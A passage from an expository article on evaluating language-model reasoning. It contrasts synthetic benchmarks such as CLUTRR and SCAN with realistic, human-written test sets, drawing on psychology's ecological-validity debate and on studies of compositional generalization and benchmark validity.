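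BERT's score of 0.37 is a poor measure of what it could do, because Sinha and colleagues froze its weights and trained only a small classifier on its output. When they added a trainable recurrent network between BERT and the classifier, accuracy rose to 0.67, the best result for any text model.

The graph network's score fell from 1.00 to 0.24 because supporting facts create loops in the diagram, and its training data had contained no loops. After training on stories with supporting facts, it scored 0.98 on them, and it did similarly well after training on the other two types. Text models didn't improve consistently with the same training.

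Surprisingly, the recurrent network did better with supporting or irrelevant facts than without them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences contain useful clues, such as a person's gender, in which case they weren't purely distractors for that model.

Every model did worse as the chains got longer. So did crowd workers, who got 85% of two-fact stories right and 77% of three-fact stories, but only 48% at four facts and 41% at six. They had up to 30 minutes for each story but took 83 seconds on average. Trained annotators with unlimited time took about six minutes and got everything right. Nobody tested people on stories with distractors.

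### Reading or reasoning?

On stories without distractors, the best text model scored 33 points below the graph network. The graph network's perfect score shows that the training stories contained enough information to learn the rules. But it doesn't show why the text models did worse, because they differed from the graph network in both design and input. The test stories also used both wording and rule combinations that did not appear in training, so a text model could have failed because of either.

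Sinha and colleagues therefore ran a control experiment in which the training and test stories shared paraphrases but rule combinations were still withheld. The text models then came close to the graph network, whether they had trained on stories of up to three facts or up to four. They could evidently handle new combinations of relations when the passages were familiar, so most of the original gap came from unfamiliar wording rather than the logic.

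This is the best argument that either SCAN or CLUTRR provides for using a generator. A low score alone would have suggested that these models couldn't reason, and someone might have spent years improving the wrong component. The researchers could test that explanation because the generator stores the facts separately from the wording, which let them make the wording familiar while keeping the logic new. In a collection of natural stories, each passage is tied to its own facts, so nobody can reuse it to describe a different family.

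A second control supports the same conclusion. Sinha and colleagues replaced the crowd workers' passages with simple template sentences like those in bAbI, and tested models on twelve pairings of training and test conditions with various distractors. The recurrent network's average accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.83, slightly above the graph network's 0.82, and BERT's rose from 0.23 to 0.58.

The control with shared paraphrases also cut the number of paraphrases to 20% of the full set, so the passages were familiar and also less varied. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of new wording from that of varied wording. Both changes concern the wording, though, so this doesn't support the idea that logic was the main problem.

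The models may also have memorized the passages. Sinha and colleagues write in an appendix that models tend to exploit the language when training and test share it. A model that has memorized which facts a passage expresses may be unable to understand a new passage, so the control is no evidence that the models could read. It is still decent evidence that they could chain relations, because even a model that had memorized the passages would have to combine those facts to answer a question about a new chain.

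*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) makes a similar comparison with a pretrained open language model, Qwen2.5-7B. It attached a small trainable network to Qwen, whose weights stayed frozen. Qwen read each story and the small network chained the relations. When the small network received the correct facts directly, it answered 1,039 of 1,048 test stories correctly (99.1%). The best version that relied on Qwen's reading got 64.6%. The same network did the chaining in both cases, so the difference must come from the reading. Qwen identified 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but it also reported a relation for 31% of the pairs of people that the story didn't connect.

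The figure of 1,039 probably overstates the network's performance a little, because Mohsenvand scored four earlier versions on the same test stories before settling on the last one. Those versions had learned extra, incorrect rules, and one of them scored only 6.7%. The 64.6% includes an 8-point gain from training on the final answers, but after that training the reader named fewer of the stated relations correctly, at most 79%. It had started using some relation words with different meanings that happened to lead the small network to the right answer.

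A model can also interpret the sentences correctly but fail to chain the relations together. In another of Mohsenvand's experiments, Qwen read plain statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker" and had to decide whether one person was an ancestor of another. It interpreted 24,190 of 24,192 sentences correctly, but its own yes-or-no answers were no better than chance with 64 or more statements. When the small network did the chaining, every answer was correct, even with 1,000 statements. The 2019 diagnosis therefore applies only to the models and stories tested then, and researchers have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

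### Wrong labels and hidden assumptions

When crowd workers write the passages, correct rules don't guarantee a correct answer, because a passage may not express the facts that the program generated.

*Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) describes a system that separates reading from reasoning: OpenAI's GPT-3 translates each story into a list of facts, and a logic program works out the answer. The system got only 68.5% of the stories without distractors right on the original benchmark. Yang and colleagues traced the problem to clear errors in the paraphrases and to generated families that made no sense. Sinha and colleagues had meanwhile released a partly corrected generator, version 1.3, and the system scored 97% on 100 new stories from it.

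Across the four conditions of version 1.3, with 100 stories each, the system answered 363 of 400 correctly. Yang and colleagues examined the other 37 and found that GPT-3 had misread the story in 21. In one story, Watt and Celestine asked their mother if they could play in the pool, and GPT-3 recorded that one of them was the other's mother. The remaining 16 were mistakes in the data. For example, one label listed Bruno as Maryann's uncle, but a distractor sentence read "Maryann told her son Bruno to give the dog a bath".

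The 4% label error rate accounts for almost half of this system's apparent failures. That rate is a minimum, because the audit covered only the stories where the system disagreed with the label and would have missed any wrong label that matched a wrong answer.

These errors also complicate the 2019 comparison. The graph network never saw the paraphrases, so faulty ones could mislead only the text models, and part of the graph network's lead may reflect bad data. Sharing paraphrases between training and test could hide the problem, since a model can learn which answer goes with a faulty passage. Yang and colleagues believe this happened with StepGame, a generated test about the positions of objects. About 10.7% of the labels they checked were wrong, and one trained system, they think, scored well partly because it had learned to repeat the mistakes. Rerunning Sinha and colleagues' control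 experiment on the corrected stories would settle how much the faulty paraphrases matter, but nobody seems to have done this.

Some answers are debatable even when the story matches the facts. Under CLUTRR's rules, the uncle of a woman's child is her brother, although he could equally be her husband's brother. The rules also treat a wife's son as the husband's son. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), a study of how models use their layers, gives a sample story that begins "Stella is the wife of Kenneth. Gregory is Stella's son." The expected answer depends on Gregory also being Kenneth's son, but he might be Kenneth's stepson.

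Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) found in *Less but Sufficient* that about 47% of their 4,361 CLUTRR questions allow a reading that involves step-relatives or in-laws. Only 330 questions avoid both this ambiguity and the need to assume that siblings share their parents, and all 330 have just two facts. None of the longer chains, which are the main reason to use CLUTRR, has an answer that follows strictly from the story.

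Most readers would guess the intended answer anyway, and so do models if they have to choose one. But when Jwa and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that allowed it to reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory, it answered 44.7% of a sample of questions correctly. When the prompt also stated CLUTRR's rules, the score rose to 89.0%. GPT-5 was probably refusing to draw conclusions that the facts didn't strictly support, which is ordinarily good reasoning. With a different prompt and no rules, it scored 91.7%.

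The trained annotators' perfect score from 2019 is a little hard to reconcile with all this. Their sample may have contained few faulty stories, or they may have learned the benchmark's conventions.

### How current models do

CLUTRR tests something different in today's models than it did in 2019. Back then, a network had to learn from examples what a grandfather was. A model like GPT-5 has already learned the rules of kinship in training, so it only has to find the facts in the story and apply those rules.

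This is still hard for models that don't get time to reason. A later version of *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-5 got 73.2% of the standard test stories right at medium reasoning effort, but 28.6% at minimal effort. When GPT-5 only extracted the facts and a program with hand-written rules handled the logic, the score at minimal effort rose to 65.4%. At medium effort the score was 72.3%, almost the same as without the program.

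Comparing these four numbers separates reading from reasoning, much as the 2019 control did. At minimal effort, GPT-5 extracted the facts fairly well but couldn't chain them on its own. With more effort, it chained them about as well as the program did, so the remaining errors probably come from misreading, ambiguous stories and wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues report several incorrect or incomplete labels. A model with flawless logic would therefore still score below 100%, and nobody has established the highest score it could reach.

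*Reason Popper-ly* (Chen and Ma, 2026) broke down the results of two newer models by chain length. In one condition the model wrote out its reasoning and answered by itself, and in the other it extracted the facts and a program combined them.

| Facts in the chain | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 89.2% | 92.9% | 86.8% | 88.9% |
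| 4–5 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| 6–7 | 68.2% | 71.8% | 64.9% | 71.3% |
| 8–10 | 59.9% | 69.5% | 56.9% | 66.8% |

Accuracy still falls as chains get longer, as Sinha and colleagues found in 2019. On the longest chains, letting a program do the logic removes only about a quarter of GPT-5.4's errors. The rest must come from extracting the facts for the program or from flaws in the benchmark itself. Both are more likely in a longer story, because a single misread or badly written sentence can make the answer wrong. Both models date from early 2026 or before and have successors, so the best current models may well do better.

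Chen and Ma also checked the individual steps of the models' written reasoning. Applying a wrong rule accounted for 43–49% of the errors detected in small open models, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely did this. Over 75% of those two models' combined detected errors involved the direction of a relation. For example, a story might state that Eve is Finn's mother. If the chain runs from Eve to Finn, the correct relation is "son", but the model uses "mother". Invented facts were almost absent. When Chen and Ma corrected the faulty steps and let GPT-5.4 continue from there, its accuracy on the longest chains rose from 59.9% to 75.1%. Their checker could recognize only steps that broke a known rule, so it would have missed many errors in reading the story.

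Distractors also remain a problem, at least for open models that answer without reasoning first. Jwa and colleagues gave seven of these models the necessary facts as a plain list, so there was little to read. Adding two irrelevant facts about people in the chain reduced the models' accuracy by 19% to 56% in relative terms. The prompt allowed them to reply that the facts were insufficient. In a separate test where the models had to answer, shuffling the facts alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 25 points.

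Even a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 can struggle with larger families. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025) reports tests on generated family trees, scored from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.92 at identifying grandsons in families of 20 people and 0 in families of 40, though it still scored 0.89 at identifying who had a sister in the larger families. The drop to 0 looks more like a failure to produce a usable answer than a gradual loss of skill, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

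Most of these tests use words that appear often in models' training data. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) tested how much this familiarity helps by describing each of 500 generated families twice. One version used ordinary words, such as "Ben is a parent of Eric". The other used invented words and defined them in the prompt, which explained, for example, that "nuk" means "is a parent of" and then stated nuk(Ben, Eric). Both versions had the same facts, question and correct answer.

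When they had to answer immediately, all four models did better with ordinary words than with invented ones. The gap was 35.6 points for Qwen3.8-27B, 26.6 and 12.0 for two versions of Google's Gemma 4, and 5.4 for the larger Qwen3.8-Max. In one family, Adam is married to Kevin, and Iris is Kevin's parent. Every model correctly called Adam the son-in-law of Iris in the ordinary version. With invented words, three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin, and the fourth answered "brother-in-law".

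The largest gap is partly due to answer format. Qwen3.8-27B gave an answer from the permitted list in only 253 of the 500 cases with invented words, and Pashby counted everything else as wrong. Format can't explain the gaps for the other three models, which nearly always gave a permitted answer. The versions with invented words were also longer because they included the definitions.

When Pashby allowed the models up to 512 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of reasoning before they answered, the gap nearly vanished for the three smaller ones. Qwen3.8-27B scored 83.6% with ordinary words and 84.8% with invented ones, and both Gemma models scored above 98% with either. These models can work with relations whose names they have only just learned, but they need to reason in some intermediate tokens first.

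## The case for realism: what artificial language leaves out

Invented words like "nuk" let a researcher separate a model's reasoning from its familiarity with English, but users don't ask chatbots questions in invented words. People who put realism first accept that such experiments can find the cause of a failure. They object that whoever writes the rules of an artificial language also decides which difficulties it contains, and may leave out the ones that matter in use. Researchers could then spend years improving scores without making models more useful.

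### An old quarrel in psychology

Psychologists were already arguing about whether experiments were too artificial in 1899. Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch, and found they escaped faster after several attempts. A critic named Mills objected that nobody could expect a cat in a small enclosure to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without pointing to anything specific that was wrong with them. Holleman, Hooge et al. (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, retell this exchange because they still hear the same vague complaint from colleagues and reviewers.

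The term "ecological validity" originally had a narrow technical meaning. The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced it in the 1940s for the correlation between a sensory cue and the thing in the environment that the cue indicates. For example, larger objects generally cast larger images on the retina, but distance also affects image size, so image size is a useful but imperfect cue to an object's real size.

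Brunswik had a different name, representative design, for his method of getting results that generalize. Psychologists try to study people who represent the population they want to describe, and Brunswik wanted them to choose tasks and situations with the same care. In *Representative Design*, Hammond (1998) gives the rule that researchers may generalize only to the kinds of circumstances and objects they have sampled.

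The two ideas later merged. In 1976 Ulric Neisser used "ecological validity" to warn that an artificial experiment may differ from everyday life in ways that could make its results irrelevant. Most people now use the term in roughly this sense. Holleman and colleagues think this change has caused confusion. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, accepts both meanings and argues that an experiment's ecological validity depends on that of its cues.

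Brunswik's meaning is useful for thinking about synthetic benchmarks because a generator changes which cues are informative. In a news article, two people with the same surname are often related, but CLUTRR uses random first names, which give no such clue. That is sensible for a test of reasoning, where surnames would be a shortcut. But surnames are a cue that usually works in the news, and CLUTRR can't measure how well a model uses it.

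Holleman and colleagues also object to the phrase "real world", which researchers rarely define. They want researchers to name the particular context they hope to generalize to. By this reasoning, a language model benchmark can be realistic only for particular contexts. Questions about legal contracts, for example, may be a realistic test of software for lawyers but of little use to a maker of household robots.

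### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

The psychologist Douglas Mook answered critics of laboratory experiments in his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*. He pointed out that many experimenters are not trying to predict everyday behaviour. They may want to test a theory's prediction about what happens in the laboratory, or to show that something can happen, even if it rarely does.

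Lake and Baroni's "jump" experiment fits this description well. Some theories of neural networks might imply that a network with 99.8% accuracy on a random split must have learned general rules. One network that reaches this accuracy but fails on "jump twice" is enough to refute those theories, even though people don't talk in SCAN's commands.

Mook also argued that when researchers do generalize, an artificial setting can make the result more convincing. This argument is harder to apply to SCAN. A network that can't handle a new verb in a language of 13 words may still handle one in English, because English text, though much messier, contains far more evidence about how verbs behave. Pretraining on English text was almost enough to solve "jump".

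His defence doesn't cover claims about how a system will perform in use, which need evidence from outside the laboratory. In psychology, Craig Anderson and colleagues compared laboratory and field research on 38 topics in 1999 and found a lot of agreement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. An artificial setting therefore doesn't make a result irrelevant. But those studies were of people, so they don't show whether artificial tests of language models agree as well with performance in use.

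### What a realistic study would involve

In 2020, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning applied the psychologists' complaint to language user interfaces, programs that people instruct in ordinary language to get something done, such as booking a flight, querying a database or directing a household robot. They left out chatbots meant for entertainment. Language user interfaces still played only a small part in daily life despite years of progress in language research. De Vries and colleagues worried that researchers had built benchmarks with plenty of data but had sacrificed its resemblance to real use.

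Their ideal study has four steps:

1. Find a group of people who need help with a task, and for whom a language interface would work better than the tools they have.
2. Record these people doing the task with a simulated system. A human "wizard" reads each request and carries it out, for example by writing a database query.
3. Train a model on the recordings to do what the wizard did.
4. Let people from the same group use the model, and measure how satisfied they are.

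The wizard, a person who stands in for the system, lets researchers collect data from users before the system exists. Recording conversations between two people wouldn't be enough, because people speak differently to machines. Ideally the users believe they are dealing with a machine, though de Vries and colleagues don't insist on this.

The fourth step catches errors that automatic scoring misses. Automatic scoring usually gives a dialogue system the correct conversation up to some point and checks only its next reply. In use, the system may make a mistake that no human wizard would make, and when the user tries to clear it up, the conversation becomes unlike any in the recordings. Only tests with live users can show whether the system recovers.

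Thorndike's reply to Mills largely doesn't apply to this proposal, which starts by naming the users and the task. But collecting the data is expensive. Most of the carefully simulated studies from earlier decades produced between tens and hundreds of utterances, far too few to train a neural network. Companies with voice assistants have much more data, but they rarely publish it because of its commercial value and their customers' privacy.

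De Vries and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a realistic test set, which can be fairly small, and training on whatever data is available. This looks even more practical now than in 2020, because a pretrained model needs much less training for a particular task. Collections of real requests to chatbots, like the one behind WildBench, have also become available.

### Five ways to depart from it

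De Vries and colleagues identify five common departures from their procedure. The most obvious is synthetic language. A generator that joins phrases freely soon produces sentences that people struggle to read. One CFQ question is whether Patrick Scully's sibling married Carolyn Zeifman, influenced Christophe Gans, and influenced "Tetsuo II: Body Hammer's art director, director, and executive producer".

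Researchers can keep the sentences readable by limiting the grammar, but then the language covers less. BabyAI, a simulated world in which software follows instructions such as "open the yellow door", restricts the use of "and" and "then" and has a vocabulary of a few dozen words. Ordinary requests also use pronouns, as in "Pick up my shoes, then bring them to the living room", but a program has trouble generating a wide variety of such references. Most synthetic datasets contain only the pronouns that someone wrote into a template.

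Generated dialogues are especially unrealistic. In one, from a set of restaurant bookings related to bAbI, a customer asks for a moderately priced British restaurant in Rome for eight people. The customer then changes all four details in separate messages: the party to six, the city to Bombay, the food to Italian, and the price to expensive. The first three messages start with "instead could it be". After each change, the assistant asks whether there is anything else to update. A model could learn to handle this exchange perfectly and be no better prepared for a customer who hesitates or changes two things at once.

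Benchmarks also depart from real use when they set tasks that nobody needs done. In the game GuessWhat, a player finds a hidden object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions. In Room2Room, people write directions for a robot moving through a building, such as "Wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall". De Vries and colleagues expect people to ask household robots to fetch things rather than tell them where to turn. They don't object to games like Minecraft, which has many players who might want a language interface.

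The third departure, collecting data from people who would never use the system, has the best evidence behind it. VQA, a dataset of more than 750,000 questions about photographs, was partly inspired by the needs of blind people, but its questions came from sighted crowd workers who were told to stump a smart robot. A later project, VizWiz, collected photographs and questions from blind people. Their questions were often conversational and sometimes incomplete, and almost always began with "what". Answering 21% of them required reading text in the picture. Many had no answer because the photograph was poor or showed the wrong thing. Models designed for VQA struggled on VizWiz, especially with questions that involved reading.

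Blind people ask many questions about labels and other text, which VQA's designers evidently didn't expect. It's hard to see how anyone could have found this out without asking blind people, because a generator can vary only the properties its designer thinks of.

VizWiz also confounds causes, as natural tests usually do. It differs from VQA in its photographs, its wording and the information its users wanted. A lower score shows that a VQA model isn't ready for blind users, but not how much of the drop comes from blurred pictures and how much from conversational questions. To find out, a researcher would have to change only one of these, for example by asking the same questions about sharper pictures of the same objects.

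The fourth departure is to give participants a script. Participants in MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about hotels, restaurants and travel, received instructions on what to look for, and some copied them almost word for word. One wrote "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", where most people would say "Chinese restaurant". The scripts also limited the search for a suitable hotel or restaurant to two attempts.

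The last departure is to allow only one question, as several datasets of real search queries do. People looking for information tend to ask a series of related questions. In one small collection of conversations with a database, 36% of the questions made sense only in context. For example, a customer who has just asked about the largest disk under $40,000 may continue with "The largest under $50,000?"

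Only the first of these five departures concerns synthetic language. The crowd workers behind VQA and MultiWOZ wrote real English, but their data could still mislead someone building a product. So the realists' argument also applies to many human-written benchmarks, and replacing a generator with crowd workers doesn't answer it.

De Vries and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they conclude cautiously that findings from synthetic benchmarks might not represent progress on practical interfaces. They concede that artificial tasks can be a good place to work on conceptual advances in how models learn, but they advise against making small improvements on a benchmark without knowing whether these carry over to anything else. Mook could have accepted most of this. SCAN was well suited to showing that recurrent networks lacked a general rule for "twice", but much less suited to a long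 competition for the highest score. The specialised method CGPS, for example, did very well on "jump" and very badly on CFQ.

### Language is not arithmetic

De Vries and colleagues mostly criticize how benchmark makers collect their data. In *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021) argue that tests like SCAN assume the wrong idea of how parts combine into a meaning. This is a deeper objection, because it would apply even to a generator that wrote excellent English.

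In arithmetic, (3 + 5) is 8 wherever it occurs. In SCAN, "jump thrice" likewise produces the same three actions whatever else the command contains. Dankers and colleagues call this local compositionality. A reader can work out the meaning of each phrase without looking at the rest of the sentence, then combine the results.

In English, the meaning of part of a sentence often can't be worked out from that part alone. In "She hated bananas and she liked dates", only the first half suggests that "dates" are fruit. The meaning of an idiom such as "raining cats and dogs" can't be worked out from its words, yet the same words behave normally elsewhere. For example, "kicked the bucket" can mean "died", but it is literal in "The child kicked the bucket off the pavement". Global compositionality allows for such cases by letting the meaning of a part depend on the wider context.

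The paradox in the title is that people seem to need to interpret phrases both locally and in light of the whole sentence. Local interpretation helps explain how people reuse familiar phrases in new sentences, but they need context to understand idioms and ambiguous words. A perfect score on SCAN shows only that a model can combine phrases locally. In principle, a low score could come from a habit of checking the context, which is useful in English but not in SCAN.

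### The English–Dutch study

To find out how models trained on natural language behave, Dankers and colleagues trained Transformers to translate from English to Dutch. They trained models on the full set of 69 million sentence pairs, on an eighth of it, and on about a million pairs, with five random seeds for each size.

They tested the models on three kinds of sentence. The synthetic sentences came from ten templates and were short and simple, like "The poet criticises the king". The "semi-natural" ones used templates too, but filled them with long phrases from real text. In one, a man reads an article about liver disease in rats. The natural sentences came directly from the translation corpus.

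SCAN's scoring method doesn't work here. A sentence has many correct translations, so there is no single answer to match, and nobody can withhold a particular combination from 69 million existing sentence pairs. Dankers and colleagues instead measured consistency by making a small change to a sentence and checking whether the parts of its translation that should stay the same did. A consistency of 0.8 means that those parts stayed the same in 80% of cases.

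Their test of systematicity, the ability to recombine familiar parts, included pairs of sentences joined by "and". In "The poet criticises the king and the farmer sees that the lawyers cry", changing "king" to "queen" shouldn't change the translation of the second half. In a harder version, they replaced the whole first sentence. For the synonym test, they swapped 20 pairs of British and American words for the same thing, such as "aubergine" and "eggplant" or "doughnut" and "donut". The table shows the consistency of the models trained on the full dataset.

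| Test sentences | One noun changed in the first sentence | Whole first sentence replaced | Synonym swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Semi-natural | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Natural | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

Even with simple synthetic sentences, the models often changed the translation of words unrelated to the edit. Replacing the first half of a natural sentence changed the translation of the second half more than half the time. In the synonym test, much of the inconsistency was in the surrounding words. The synonym's own translation stayed the same in 85% of the natural examples, but the whole sentence's translation stayed the same in only 63%. In one of the odder errors, the models sometimes translated the doughnut in a sentence about a king eating one as "ezel", Dutch for donkey.

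Consistency rose with the amount of training data. When the whole first sentence changed, consistency on natural sentences rose from 0.25 with the smallest training set to 0.47 with the largest. Dankers and colleagues find this awkward, because the main attraction of compositionality is supposed to be that a learner needs only a few examples.

The comparison between synthetic and natural sentences partly supports the case for realism. Testing only synthetic sentences would have overestimated consistency on natural text, which was 0.47 in the hardest condition, compared with 0.82 on synthetic sentences. Part of that gap may reflect length, since a longer translation has more words that can change.

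But the semi-natural sentences gave nearly the same averages as the natural ones. This suggests that a researcher can keep the control that templates provide and still get a realistic result, if the phrases inside them come from real text. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because in the test with joined sentences the researchers chose natural sentences of similar length and word frequency. They also found a slightly different mix of changes in the two sets when they later examined the errors by hand.

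### Idioms and the effect of context

Dankers and colleagues used the idiom test to check the opposite, whether models take in enough context. They chose 20 English idioms that were common in the training data and normally had a non-literal Dutch translation. For example, a good translation of "by heart" is "uit het hoofd", literally "from the head". They counted a translation as too literal if it contained "hart", the Dutch word for heart.

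Early in training, the models produced little except common Dutch words. Then they translated the idioms word for word, and later they learned the correct translations. The word-for-word phase suggests that they had learned a general rule and were applying it to exceptions, much as a child says "goed" before learning "went".

This time semi-natural sentences were a poor substitute for natural ones. The models translated idioms literally more often in both kinds of template than in natural text. A typical template sentence was "The poet criticises the king that said 'I knew the formula by heart'", which gives the model little reason to expect an idiom. When the researchers surrounded the idioms with ten random words, the models translated nearly all of them literally ("out of the blue" became "uit het blauwe"), even some they rarely got wrong otherwise.

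In this case the artificial setting changed the behaviour that the researchers wanted to measure. An artificial appearance may also change how current models behave, because their output sometimes includes a suspicion that they are being tested.

### Were the inconsistencies mistakes?

Translations can be inconsistent without being wrong, so Dankers and colleagues examined 900 inconsistent pairs by hand. In the systematicity test, 40% of the changes involved an error in one of the two translations. Another 38% were harmless rewording, 16% reflected an ambiguity in the English, and 6% were differences in formatting. Models trained on less data made more of the errors, while those trained on more data tended to reword.

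A SCAN-style rule that counts every change as a failure would therefore have been wrong more often than right, which supports the linguistic objection. However, the researchers looked for signs that the rewording was a sensible response to the new context, such as a change of tone after a switch from British to American spelling, and found none. The models treated idioms too locally and ordinary phrases not locally enough, so they weren't departing from local composition because English required it.

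The 2021 models were far smaller than current ones and only translated, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the argument about language doesn't depend on them. Dankers and colleagues trained the models on natural text but found the inconsistencies by changing one noun or one synonym at a time, which is the method that defenders of synthetic benchmarks recommend.

### How benchmark makers justify their tests

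The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues gives an idea of how often researchers check whether their tests measure what they should. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 experts read the rest and kept 445. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so small differences between the review's percentages don't mean much.

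Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure. About a third compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". In 12.3% of cases, all of the benchmark's items came from datasets chosen for convenience, and in another 27.0%, some of them did.

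These figures describe common practice. They don't show that benchmarks with constructed tasks were less valid than the others, because Bean and colleagues didn't test whether scores on any of the benchmarks predicted performance in actual use.

They make eight recommendations:

- Define the phenomenon.
- Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
- Choose items that represent the whole task.
- Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
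- Prepare for contamination.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors.
- Justify the claim that the test is valid.

Asking for representative items is very close to Brunswik's demand, but it doesn't always favour natural material. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers. Although AIME is a real exam, a generator that draws numbers of all sizes would be more representative on this point.

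The advice to measure only one phenomenon also favours experimental control. The GSM8K paper says that its word problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues want to know how much each contributes. CLUTRR's generator was built to answer that kind of question.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what they claim to, using results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should broadly agree about which models are more biased. In some cases, though, benchmarks agreed more when they shared a design feature, such as answer format, than when they claimed to measure the same thing. Results on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, were more closely related to results on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests, at least when it was scored by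 accuracy. So although BBQ is about a real social problem, its accuracy score may mostly measure reasoning.

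## The case for compromise: controlled tests built from human-written material

CLUTRR's most informative experiment used passages crowd workers wrote, and Dankers and colleagues found faults in translation models by changing single words in real sentences. Both studies kept some control and some realism. Many benchmark makers now do this deliberately by starting with human-written material and controlling part of it, accepting that more control usually makes a test less natural.

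These tests differ in what researchers control. Some researchers leave every question as it is and choose only which ones the model trains on. Others turn questions into templates so they can change the names and numbers. More recently, researchers have asked language models to write the items, which gives them varied wording without paying crowd workers.

### Controlling only the split

In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) asked whether methods that did well on SCAN could also handle the many ways people phrase a question. They used two collections of human-written questions, in which each question is paired with a formal query that the model has to produce. GeoQuery has 880 questions about US geography, such as how many states are next to major rivers. Spider has about 10,000 questions about databases in 138 subject areas, of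 which they used 4,376.

They divided each collection in three ways:

- The length split puts shorter examples in the training set and longer ones in the test set.
- The template split replaces specific names or values in the queries with placeholders, then keeps each resulting pattern in only one of the two sets.
- The compound-divergence split adapts Keysers and colleagues' method, which makes the combinations in the two sets as different as possible.

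Human-written questions have no record of the rules behind them, but formal queries have a strict syntax, so Shaw and colleagues counted combinations only in the queries. In GeoQuery, "longest" and "river" are atoms, and "longest(river)" is a compound. Their algorithm starts with a random split and swaps examples until every atom occurs at least once in training. It then keeps swapping pairs as long as this increases the compound divergence.

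The table shows the share of correct queries for a small version of T5 and for a hybrid system that adds a grammar to it.

| Split | GeoQuery, T5 | GeoQuery, hybrid | Spider, T5 | Spider, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (GeoQuery) or random (Spider) | 92.9% | 92.9% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Template | 87.0% | 88.8% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Length | 39.1% | 52.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Compound divergence | 54.3% | 56.6% | 60.9% | 60.8% |

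T5's large drops show that trouble with new combinations isn't limited to artificial languages. Some of its errors also look like those models make on artificial languages. For the question about states next to major rivers, T5 wrote a query with "major" followed by "intersection", a sequence that occurred 28 times in training. The correct sequence, "major" followed by "river", never occurred in training.

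This approach keeps the questions as people wrote them, but the researcher can't add more. The compound divergence of the GeoQuery split reached only 0.19, compared with about 0.7 for CFQ, although the two figures use different definitions of a compound. A small collection also contains many rare words. Of T5's errors on this split, 53% involved an atom that occurred in only one training example, so the model may have failed because it had too little training on the word. With a generator, Shaw and colleagues could have tested this by adding more examples of the word. Spider's template split has a similar flaw, since 30.3% of its test questions need an atom that never occurs in training. T5 got 53.9% of these right and 61.6% of the others.

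The hybrid, which combines a grammar with T5, shows what human wording adds to the difficulty. The grammar starts with one rule for each training example. An algorithm then replaces groups of specific rules with more general ones until it can't make the description of the data any shorter. If the grammar can interpret a new question, the hybrid uses that result; otherwise it uses T5's answer.

On SCAN, the algorithm compressed 16,727 examples into 21 rules, and the hybrid scored 100% on every split. On GeoQuery, the algorithm compressed 600 examples into 234 rules. On the compound-divergence split, the grammar could interpret only 43.7% of the test questions, but it got 94.1% of those right. On Spider, the algorithm produced 4,155 rules from 3,282 examples, and the grammar could interpret at most 1.5% of the test questions in any split. The method that solved SCAN therefore helped a little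 on GeoQuery and not at all on Spider, both of which are human-written. The failure on Spider is partly due to SQL, which often spreads the meaning of one phrase across several distant clauses.

### Turning questions into templates

A template gives the researcher more control because it can produce new items. The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple, who suspected that high scores on GSM8K partly reflected contamination. They turned each of 100 GSM8K test questions into a template by marking the names and numbers that could change.

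One of their problems concerns a boy picking fruit. Its template works roughly like this:

> [Name] picks *x* [fruit] on Friday and *y* on Saturday. On Sunday, [name] picks twice as many as on Friday. How many does [name] have in total?

The answer is *x* + *y* + 2*x*. With Oliver, kiwis, 44 and 58, it is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. With Sofia, plums, 31 and 47, it is 31 + 47 + 62 = 140. The wording and steps are the same in both, so a solver who understands one should be able to do the other.

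Each template also has conditions that keep the problem sensible. For example, if Sofia picked half as many plums on Sunday as on Friday, *x* would have to be even. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that the original numbers still gave the original answer, read ten samples from each template, and re-examined any question that fewer than two models got right.

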